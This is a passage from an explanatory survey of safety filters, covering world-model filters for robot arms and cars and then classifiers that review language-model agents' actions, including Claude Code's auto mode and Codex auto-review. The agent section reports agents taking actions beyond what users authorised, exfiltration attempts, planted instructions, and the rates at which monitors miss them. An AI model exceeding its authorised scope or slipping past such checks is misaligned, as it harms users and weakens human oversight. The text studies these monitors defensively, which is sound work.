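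The formula for the safety value makes such errors more harmful because it takes the maximum over actions. Suppose the car is too close to the rectangle to turn away. For four of its five actions, the model correctly predicts a crash, with a value of −0.5. For the fifth, it wrongly predicts an escape, with a value of 0.4. The maximum is 0.4, so the filter treats the state as safe, and the fallback policy learns to choose the fifth action. Training the filter can therefore steer it toward situations its world model gets wrong, much as training steered the Road Runner agent toward situations its filter got wrong.

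### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, adds a second failure set containing the transitions that the world model can't predict reliably. To find these transitions, the researchers train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Their predictions should be similar where there are plenty of recordings, but can differ elsewhere because the data doesn't constrain them.

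Each network predicts the mean and spread of a bell curve. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The uncertainty score, the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*, is the entropy of the average of these curves minus the average of their separate entropies. The subtraction removes the randomness that the networks predict, which should leave only epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks predict the position of a block and their means differ by 4 millimetres. If each predicts a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the score is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two networks with equal standard deviations. If each predicts a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, the score is only 0.12, because the difference between the means is small compared with the expected randomness.

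The score applies to a state and action together because a hallucinated state looks familiar on its own. Seo and colleagues tested this with a simulated car, using recordings that contained no failures. A filter built with a detector that used only the predicted states classified 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for a filter built with UNISafe's score.

With u as the score of the latest transition, ε as the threshold and κ as a positive constant, the new margin is

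margin = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the score exceeds the threshold. In the five-action example, the hallucinated escape now has a negative value, so the filter detects that the car is in danger.

Shithil and Liu's filter, described earlier, also blocks unfamiliar actions. UNISafe goes further by including unfamiliarity in the reachability calculation, so it can steer away before every remaining action is unfamiliar. If the score is still too high for the fallback action, the robot halts and a person has to step in. In a real game of Jenga, changing the target block's colour didn't trigger a halt, but a larger change in the scene did. Halting is a sensible last resort for a robot arm playing Jenga but wouldn't be for a drone in flight.

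### What the calibration guarantees

Nobody can collect a representative sample of situations that the robot has never encountered. Seo and colleagues therefore use conformal calibration on held-out recordings of familiar situations. In one simulated task with 100 such recordings, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each recording, find the score that 95 per cent of its transitions don't exceed.
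2. Sort the 100 results.
3. Use the 96th smallest as the threshold ε.

If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recordings, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that at least 95 per cent of its transitions will score no higher than ε. In 100 steps, such a run will usually have no more than five false alarms.

The guarantee for the Jenga robot is weaker. Both figures are 90 per cent, and it is based on only 30 recordings. It also holds only on average over the possible sets of recordings. There is about a 4 per cent chance of drawing a set of 30 for which fewer than 80 per cent of new runs will meet the condition.

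None of this limits how many dangerous or unfamiliar transitions the filter will miss. If the networks always agreed exactly, every score and the threshold would be zero, and the detector would never flag a transition, yet the guarantee would still hold. A prediction with a low score can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only this component and that the filter as a whole can still fail.

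The filter's error rates depend heavily on the threshold. In the test without recorded failures, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states that the filter classified as safe from 5 to 56 per cent. Lowering the calibrated threshold by 0.3 instead reduced that share to 3 per cent but increased the share of safe states classified as unsafe from 7 to 15 per cent.

### Results with blocks

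In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
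| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The version in the last row measures how much the networks' predictions differ but doesn't subtract the randomness they expect, so it also avoids movements that are familiar but naturally unpredictable. It failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although the paper's text reports that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate. However, the robot finished many more tasks with UNISafe.

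The results also depended on the policy being filtered. With a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, the plain latent filter raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent. UNISafe lowered the failure rate to 15 per cent but left 28 per cent of tasks unfinished. When the researchers also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, this policy failed 58 per cent of the time without a filter and 31 per cent with UNISafe.

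Treating unfamiliarity as danger helps most when data are scarce. In another test with the simulated car, the researchers combined 1,000 expert runs, which avoided the unsafe set, with varying numbers of random runs. With 50 random runs, UNISafe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 93 per cent, and the plain filter's was 84 per cent. With 500, both reached 97 per cent.

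For the Jenga test, the researchers trained the world model on 720 runs of a real robot arm, 90 of them failures. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and in 82 per cent with the plain filter, even though the plain filter had a stricter threshold. Because all 50 sequences had ended in failure, this test measures missed violations but not false blocks. The blocks also started in nearly the same arrangement each time. Seo and colleagues say the filter can't work reliably on a completely different tower, although it can detect that the tower is unfamiliar.

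### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

All the networks in the ensemble learn from the same recordings and take the same latent state as input, so they can all make the same mistake. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks the real error in recurrent state-space models, the kind of world model that UNISafe uses.

They trained such models five times on each of four simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot. They picked some starting states where the predictions of an ensemble of five networks differed least and others where they differed most. From each state, the world model predicted 50 steps ahead without seeing any new images. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

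The position errors grew over the 50 steps, but the disagreement didn't. It stayed low from familiar starting states, while from unfamiliar ones it started high and soon fell to the same low level, even though the predictions were still getting worse. Berger and colleagues found evidence that the predicted path drifts back to situations that are common in the training data, where the networks agree again. These situations also tended to have high rewards, so the model predicted more reward than the actions earned. The researchers describe the drift as an observation based on plots of the predicted paths and leave a formal account to future work.

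This finding only partly undermines UNISafe. Disagreement did detect the unfamiliar situation at the start, and UNISafe's safety value depends on the worst margin along the predicted path, so a single step above the threshold counts even if every later step looks familiar. UNISafe can still fail if the first step scores just below the threshold and the model then predicts a return to familiar states that the real robot doesn't make. The experiment may also understate the problem, because Berger and colleagues used disagreement to pick the unfamiliar starting states. Their test therefore couldn't include unfamiliar states on which the networks agreed from the start.

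Two other papers suggest that other kinds of models share this weakness. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2025) reports that measured epistemic uncertainty can collapse as networks grow, in models ranging from simple networks to modern image classifiers. If the same happens in world models, larger ones could give weaker warnings. A 2026 position paper on uncertainty estimation, *Position*, argues that when a model is biased, standard methods attribute too much of the uncertainty to randomness in the data and too little to the model. UNISafe subtracts the part attributed to randomness, so this error would lower its score.

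### Learning from wrong predictions

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, give an example in which the ensemble provides no warning because its networks agree on a wrong prediction. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. If the car normally moves 10 centimetres per step, it moves 15 in the slippery area. But the images and actions look ordinary, so every network still predicts 10.

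One step later, however, the camera shows that the car is 5 centimetres further on than predicted. Cao and Bansal's filter uses this error to decide how cautious to be. After each step, it measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image. From the errors so far, it chooses a radius q. It then judges the next proposed action by the worst state within that radius of the prediction ẑ:

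cautious value = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4 and the switching threshold is 0.15. If the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the most dangerous direction, a radius of 0.5 gives a cautious value of 0.3, and the action passes. A radius of 2 gives a value of zero, and the fallback policy takes over. In practice, the filter searches for the worst state by stepping down the slope of V, which may not find the true minimum.

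The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a form of conformal calibration that keeps adjusting while the system runs. The designer chooses a target share α of steps on which the error may exceed the radius. A working value α_t starts at α and changes after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − miss_t)

Here miss_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. The next radius covers roughly a fraction 1 − α_t of the errors so far. In the experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each miss therefore lowers α_t by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so α_t stays level on average when one step in five is a miss. If the first step is a miss, the next radius has to cover 84 per cent of past errors instead of 80. If the first five steps are all misses, α_t reaches zero and the formula gives an infinite radius.

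The filter needs the cap q_max because an infinite radius would include every possible latent state, even the worst, and the filter would block everything. Cao and Bansal set the cap using held-out runs, in almost the same way as UNISafe sets its threshold. The filter starts with this maximum radius, before it has measured any errors.

### What the coverage theorem adds

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

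α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) ÷ (λT)

T is the number of steps, and α_cal and α_traj are the error rates chosen when setting the cap. An error larger than the actual radius must be larger than either q or q_max. The adaptive method limits how often errors exceed q, whatever the data, and the calibration of the cap limits how often they exceed q_max. The proof adds these two limits.

In the simulated robot-arm test, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05, so the limit is 0.3 + 17/T. Over 100 steps, the theorem therefore guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error exceeds the radius at most 47 per cent of the time. As T grows, the limit falls towards 30 per cent.

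That is a weak guarantee, and it limits prediction errors rather than violations. It also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs. A slippery area missing from those runs breaks this assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover the example that motivated the method. The main evidence for the filter is therefore its measured results.

### Tests on the slippery area and with robot arms

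When the car entered the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply, the cautious value fell, and the filter steered away from the obstacle in time. UNISafe's score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. The car also crashed with the adaptive filter by Huriot and colleagues, which adjusts its threshold by comparing the safety value with its training target. Here, both came from the same wrong model.

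In a more complex simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter failed least often and succeeded about as often as the alternatives. The researchers then made the world model less accurate by changing its time step or feeding it delayed images. Their filter now had the highest success rate, and it failed much less often than the plain latent filter or Huriot's. UNISafe failed least often, but it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy, so the arm often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions, partly because the original policy had never learned to resume a task after an interruption.

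In the hardware test, an arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed attempts under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

- Under normal conditions, all four filters prevented many of the failures.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, the plain filter and Huriot's filter prevented few failures. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's filter still prevented many.
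- When the camera images arrived ten steps late, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative.

An ensemble can detect a strange action before the robot carries it out, as the jerking test shows. The observed error reveals problems that look ordinary beforehand, but only after at least one prediction has been wrong. If the car reaches the slippery area right next to a wall, the warning may come too late. The two signals could therefore complement each other, but Cao and Bansal didn't test them together.

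Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, point out a problem with any search for the worst nearby state. A latent state can be nearby even though the robot couldn't physically reach it. In their example, a car's steering randomly reverses. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe, because reversing the steering has no effect when the wheels are straight. But a search that includes unreachable states can still find one in which the car swerves into the obstacle, and the filter then blocks a safe action.

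Their method considers only predictions that are close to the model's own in relative entropy and that don't look unfamiliar. It sets these limits by conformal calibration, then computes the action that is safest under the worst of the remaining predictions, much as a robust shield plans for the worst probabilities in its intervals. On a real arm, it cut the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. The method handles randomness that UNISafe ignores, such as whether an egg sliding off a spatula will flip over. It would probably help less in the slippery area, where the model confidently predicts the wrong speed.

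### What the encoder leaves out

All of these filters depend on the latent state containing the information that matters for safety. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this with a simulated ball in a maze that had a randomly placed block only the camera could detect. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

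The world model's encoder gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states. Training had rewarded it for predicting the ball's movement, and it had discarded information about the block. A filter that reads only this latent state has to make the same decision in both scenes, so it either stops a safe action or misses a violation. An ensemble can't solve the problem because its networks read the same latent state.

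Mootz and colleagues also reversed the direction of the calibration. UNISafe calibrates on familiar transitions to limit false alarms, while they calibrate on labelled unsafe actions to limit missed violations, as Feldman and colleagues did with stopped runs. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 held-out episodes and set the blocking threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score. A new unsafe action from the same distribution then has at most a 2 per cent chance of passing. They compared three sources for the latent state:

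| Source of the latent state | Unsafe actions passed | Unsafe actions passed when the block was the cause | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first column is close to 2 per cent for all three, as the theorem predicts. But the 2 per cent limit applies only to the average over all kinds of unsafe action, and the miss rate for collisions with the block was 15 per cent. Most of the other dangers came from the maze's walls, which the filter could avoid using only the ball's position and speed.

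With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The share of runs ending in contact with a wall fell from 37 to 6 per cent, and contact with the block fell from 11 to 1 per cent. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped very little.

Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious a filter must be with a given latent state by sorting similar states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of all safe examples that fall in a cell with at least one unsafe example. They prove that a filter which makes one decision per cell must block at least this share of safe examples to catch every unsafe example in the data. The overlap was about 96 per cent for the world model's latent state and 45 per cent for the separate encoder's. The trained filters in the table blocked a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap because they could make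 different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration data came from random actions, so the 2 per cent limit may not hold for the actions a planner proposes.

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) calibrate the dynamics model and the failure classifier separately. Their system is a planner rather than a filter, and it looks for plans that stay in the safe and familiar region even if every prediction error reaches the calibrated limit. To cover the dynamics errors over a whole plan, it divides the permitted failure probability among the steps, so longer plans need more held-out data. The guarantee assumes that errors during use follow the same distribution as the calibration errors. And if the encoder leaves an obstacle out of the latent state, a small prediction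 error in that state doesn't show that the path is clear.

### Why a safe robot may stall

A filter that switches completely to its fallback can prevent every failure without completing any more tasks. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* reports 60 trials with the bag of Skittles. Without a filter, the robot spilled the sweets in 62 per cent of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38 per cent. With a switching filter, it never spilled them, but it still lifted the bag safely in 38 per cent of trials and stalled in the rest.

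A barrier filter could make smaller corrections, but yes-or-no labels don't give it the gradual slope it needs. The paper relates the steepness of the safety value to the steepness of the margin. If L_V and L_ℓ are the largest slopes of the two functions, L_f is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states, and γ is the discount factor, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γL_f) }

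A smooth margin therefore leads to a smooth value. The paper concludes that a smooth value also requires a smooth margin, but an upper limit can't establish that, so the evidence for this claim comes from the experiments. The theorem also requires γL_f to be below 1. UNISafe's training ends with γ at 0.9999, so the condition then allows one step to increase the distance between states by only about 0.01 per cent.

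The researchers smooth the margin by picking random points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalising the classifier if its slope there differs from a chosen value. This needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, it cut the largest change in the margin between two steps from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing accuracy.

The safety value is also inaccurate for the actions that the filter has to evaluate, because it learns mostly from the fallback policy's actions, which may never include grasping or dragging the bag. The researchers therefore took half of the practice runs from a policy attempting the task. In a separate test without this mixture, a barrier filter made erratic movements and spilled the sweets in 20 per cent of trials.

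In the 60-trial comparison, the barrier filter with both changes never spilled and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Without the smoother margin, it did no better than the switching filter. Most of the remaining stalls came from one of the three starting positions, where the robot failed to lift the bag in 60 per cent of trials. The filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations the original policy had never learned to handle.

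## Filters for the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads the user's request and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes its next action as text, such as a shell command, a file edit or a click on a web page. A filter can check the action before another program carries it out. For these filters, the state is the text record, which is different in every run, and the constraint is usually a list of written rules or a collection of judged examples. No formula gives the boundary of a rule like "don't delete anything the user would miss", so designers either reduce the record to a few facts or have another language model judge it.

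### Predicting where a run is heading

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as Pro2Guard, reduces the record by describing each situation only with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions that an expert has chosen. For a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. The three answers give at most eight states, and the expert marks the unsafe one.

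The software then records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of about 17 per cent. The software also adds one imaginary observation of every transition the expert considers possible, so that it does not treat a rare transition as impossible. The result is a *Markov chain*, which is like a Markov decision process without the choice of action, because the probabilities already reflect the agent's habits.

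A model checker calculates the probability that the agent will never reach the unsafe state, and the filter intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ. Suppose the robot is out of the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it returns with probability 0.7, stays out within the time limit with probability 0.2, and exceeds the limit with probability 0.1. The probability that it exceeds the limit before returning is 0.1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.125. Ignoring later absences, the probability of staying safe is therefore 0.875, so the filter intervenes if θ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.7.

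The probabilistic shields assumed that the agent would act as safely as possible from the next step on. ProbGuard assumes that the agent will keep behaving as usual, so it can intervene while a violation is likely but still avoidable. The drawback is that the chain describes one particular agent, and a new model or prompt can change how that agent behaves. The calculation also starts from the current state, so its result is the same whatever action the agent proposes next.

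When the filter intervenes, it either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt and lets the agent choose again. The warning gives the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, but the agent can ignore it.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also give a PAC guarantee. The software needs between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. They used only 30 per task. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the figure of 185 for a simple frequency, gives a margin of about 0.25 for 30 runs, so if the estimate is 0.75, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. They acknowledge that their experiments fall short of the guarantee and that it doesn't cover badly chosen questions. Without a question about whether there is hot oil on the stove, for example, the chain doesn't distinguish a pan of oil from a pan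 of water.

The household tests ran in a simulator and used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. Without a filter, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe and 59.4 per cent completed the task. The last two columns compare each setting with those figures.

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs prevented | Completed runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
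| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 20% |

A filter that stopped runs at random would prevent some percentage of unsafe runs and lose the same percentage of completed ones. Stopping at 0.5 is only slightly better. The warning prevented more unsafe runs and lost fewer completed ones than stopping at 0.5, which suggests that the agent could often find a safe way to finish once it knew about the danger.

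The second test used the driving simulator Apollo, whose software isn't a language model. With θ at 0.3, the filter warned of every violation and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The average warning came up to 16 seconds before the violation, but in one of the seven scenarios it came only a hundredth of a second before, which is less than the calculation time of about a tenth of a second. Raising θ gave earlier warnings in most scenarios, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 75 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7.

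### Replacing an action instead of refusing it

Stopping an agent is safe only if nothing bad happens while it does nothing. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter called ReGuard that writes a replacement action instead. It applies the safety value from the camera-based robot filters to text, using a small language model's internal representation of the situation as the latent state. They trained ReGuard by reinforcement learning in a simulator. If the value of the proposed action is zero or less, ReGuard's fallback policy takes over.

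In one test, an agent on a shopping site had to bring a cart under a 50-dollar budget before checkout, with time to remove only a few items. Suppose the cart totals 80 dollars, the agent can remove only two more items, and the two most expensive cost 12 and 10 dollars. The total can't fall below 58 dollars, so the agent is already in the unsafe set even though it hasn't bought anything. ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts. The small model it was trained from did so from five, but GPT-4o also did so from seven without any special training.

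In a driving simulation described in text, ReGuard's fallback policy reached the goal in 77 per cent of runs and failed in 19 per cent when it controlled the car throughout. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, reached the goal in 40 per cent. A version of the filter that received the car's exact position reached the goal in 85 per cent, so working from text lowered the success rate relatively little. ReGuard's errors were mostly unsafe actions that it let through. It passed 44 per cent of the actions from which its own fallback went on to fail, but flagged only 1 per cent of those from which a good driver could have recovered.

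Pandya and colleagues compared it with a filter modelled on Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier. They trained this second filter to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action, and a moving car can't be halted that way. The filtered agent reached the goal no more often than the unfiltered one. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the classifier predicted only one step ahead and often flagged danger when it was too late to recover.

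ReGuard could also work by giving advice. When it gave advice only in danger, a simulated driver's failure rate fell from 55 to 25 per cent. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the rate fell from 68 to 57 per cent. In this test, the researchers gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to word the advice persuasively.

Training needs a simulator that reliably shows when something has gone wrong, which is the main obstacle to wider use. Many designers instead ask a language model to predict the consequences of an action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with four models as agents. When an action could be blocked because the language model predicted a bad outcome, compliance with the rules in digital office work rose for all four agents, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Task completion fell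 for three of them, by up to 8 points, and the agents used about six times as much text. In simulated household tasks, only one of the four completed a larger share of tasks with confirmed safety.

Zhao and colleagues also corrupted the predictions on purpose, and some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

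### Error rates of deployed classifiers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. Its constraint is a written list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversible deletion or sending internal data to outsiders, and users can edit the list. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and judges whether the user authorised the latest action. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

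The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at length about any action the first flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user.

At the published false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block, but with this fallback each one usually leads only to a retry.

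*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar filter for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most actions run inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews any request to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask the user.

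Outside researchers have also published error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's classifier on tasks written to leave the permitted scope or risk unclear. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 as an action filter on a curated set of violations and on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in text the agent reads.

| Filter and source | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed violations | False blocks |
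|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only (Anthropic) | 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages (Anthropic) | The same 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, both stages (Anthropic) | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code (Ji and colleagues) | Ambiguous tasks, 160 actions in all | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% | Up to 0.9% |
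| Codex (Trębacz and colleagues) | Synthetic planted instructions | 0.7% | Up to 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (*What Can Be Enforced?*) | Curated violations | 15% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (*What Can Be Enforced?*) | AgentDojo | 46% | 10% |

The two companies measured false blocks on their own employees' ordinary work, and Anthropic's sample contained 10,000 actions. The figure for Codex is an upper limit because some of the denials may have been correct.

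The second stage of Anthropic's classifier removed about 95 per cent of the false blocks but more than doubled the missed violations. The 17 per cent miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent. The miss rate also depends on the test set. Ji and colleagues found a rate of 81 per cent when they counted all 253 actions that changed something, including those that the system allows without consulting the classifier. They don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figure, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests than their test.

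The alternative to the classifier is a person, and people did much worse in a later experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. Testers blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the result is a problem for any filter that learns from human vetoes. Unlike the Atari overseer, who watched for one known catastrophe, these testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and a classifier trained on their decisions would learn that those commands were acceptable.

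### Uncertainty about the rule itself

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Such cases involve uncertainty about the constraint. For example, a request to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a program) may cover only the copies on the user's computer, or also the copies shared with colleagues. A guardrail with a posterior could give the narrower reading a probability of 0.8 and the broader one 0.2, and block the deletion of shared branches because it would be harmful if the narrower reading were correct. The deployed classifiers return a verdict and, when they block an action, a reason, but neither company's account mentions probabilities for different readings of a request.

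The other filters don't keep competing interpretations of the rule either. ProbGuard estimates probabilities for what the agent will do, but an expert fixes what counts as unsafe. ReGuard outputs a single safety score for one fixed definition of failure. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a filter with a third verdict, "hold", for weak evidence or risk that has built up over several steps. This lets the filter respond to uncertainty, but it doesn't record which rules are uncertain.

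A filter that learns each user's preferences comes closer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share with various tools. They used the firm answers of 181 participants to build a predictor of whether a person would allow a new request. The predictor gives a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with recommendations based on people who answered similarly.

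The predictor was right 85.1 per cent of the time. It allowed 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused and refused 14.8 per cent of those they had allowed. It also outputs its confidence, so a designer can leave doubtful cases to the user. With a strict confidence threshold, accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent, but the predictor then decided only 25.9 per cent of requests.

With no earlier decisions from the user, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, slightly below the 69 per cent that allowing every request would have achieved. Decisions on one to four earlier tasks raised accuracy to 77.7 per cent. The confidence score therefore partly reflects epistemic uncertainty about the user's wishes. But it is a single number from a language model, not a posterior, and it can't be used to identify which preference is unclear or which question would settle it.

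Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the filter's caution according to what happens. Several overseers, which can be small language models or simple rules, score each candidate action and a cautious baseline such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ is the sum of the differences between the two scores, ignoring their signs. The filter picks the action with the highest value of

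usefulness − λΔ

If an action is 5 points more useful than the baseline and has a penalty of 2, the filter chooses it as long as λ is below 2.5. After each step, the filter adjusts λ much as Cao and Bansal's robot filter adjusts its radius. It raises λ after a violation and lowers it slightly after a harmless step. If α, the target rate of violations, is 0.1, nine harmless steps lower λ as much as one violation raises it.

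Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of violations doesn't exceed α, whatever situations the agent meets, provided that a high enough λ makes the agent safe. The overseers don't have to be right about the constraint, because the filter becomes stricter whenever they let too much through. But because the filter ignores the signs, even an overseer that rates an action as much safer than the baseline increases that action's penalty. The filter also needs feedback on every violation. If the agent deletes a file and nobody notices, the filter records the step as harmless and becomes slightly more permissive.

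## How a policy learns behind a filter

A policy learns by trying actions and observing the results, and a filter prevents some of those trials. Many researchers have therefore assumed that filtering hinders learning and lowers the reward a policy can eventually reach. Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems. The policy may keep outputting a forbidden action while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the system jerk back and forth, a behavior control engineers call *chattering*.

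*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually get as much reward as the best policy that never causes a violation, provided the filter blocks exactly the actions that could take the system out of the largest safe set.

### The theorem

Oh and colleagues require the system to avoid the failure set with probability one. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in the largest safe set. A *perfect filter* φ passes every safe proposed action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe action.

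The theorem treats the filter as part of the environment. In the *filtered decision process*, the agent may propose any action a in state s, but the next state s′ and the reward depend on the executed action φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

The learner needs no information about the filter. In this process, "accelerate towards the wall" is just another action that makes the car brake.

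The proof has three steps:

1. *Safety.* Training starts inside the safe set and every executed action keeps the system there, so the system never leaves, however bad the policy is.
2. *Convergence.* The filter's rule never changes, so the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process. An algorithm that finds the best policy in any such process also finds it here, as long as the usual conditions hold, such as trying every action often enough.
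3. *Optimality.* In each state, the best policy picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected future reward. Suppose a state has two safe actions worth 4 and 7, and an unsafe one that the filter replaces with the first. The agent behind the filter chooses among 4, 7 and 4. An agent that obeys the safety rule by itself chooses between 4 and 7. The maximum is 7 for both. This holds in every state, so the same equation determines the best achievable reward in both processes. With future rewards discounted, that equation has only one solution.

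A policy whose reward is close to the best possible in the filtered process is therefore equally close to the best safe policy, provided the engineer deploys it with the same filter. The third step also shows that the choice of fallback action does not change the best achievable reward, because it only changes which number appears twice in the list. The choice may still affect how quickly the agent learns.

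### When the filter is too cautious

A learned filter usually keeps the system in a smaller set than the largest safe one. The proof still holds with "allowed" in place of "safe" throughout, as long as some allowed action always keeps the system inside the smaller set. But the conclusion is weaker, because the policy is the best only among those the filter allows.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe corridor, which earns 10, or go the long way round, which earns 5. The filter was learned from demonstrations that never used the corridor, so it blocks the corridor and sends the robot the long way. The robot then earns 5 whichever route it proposes. More training behind the filter can't raise that to 10, and the robot can't learn from its own experience that the corridor would earn more.

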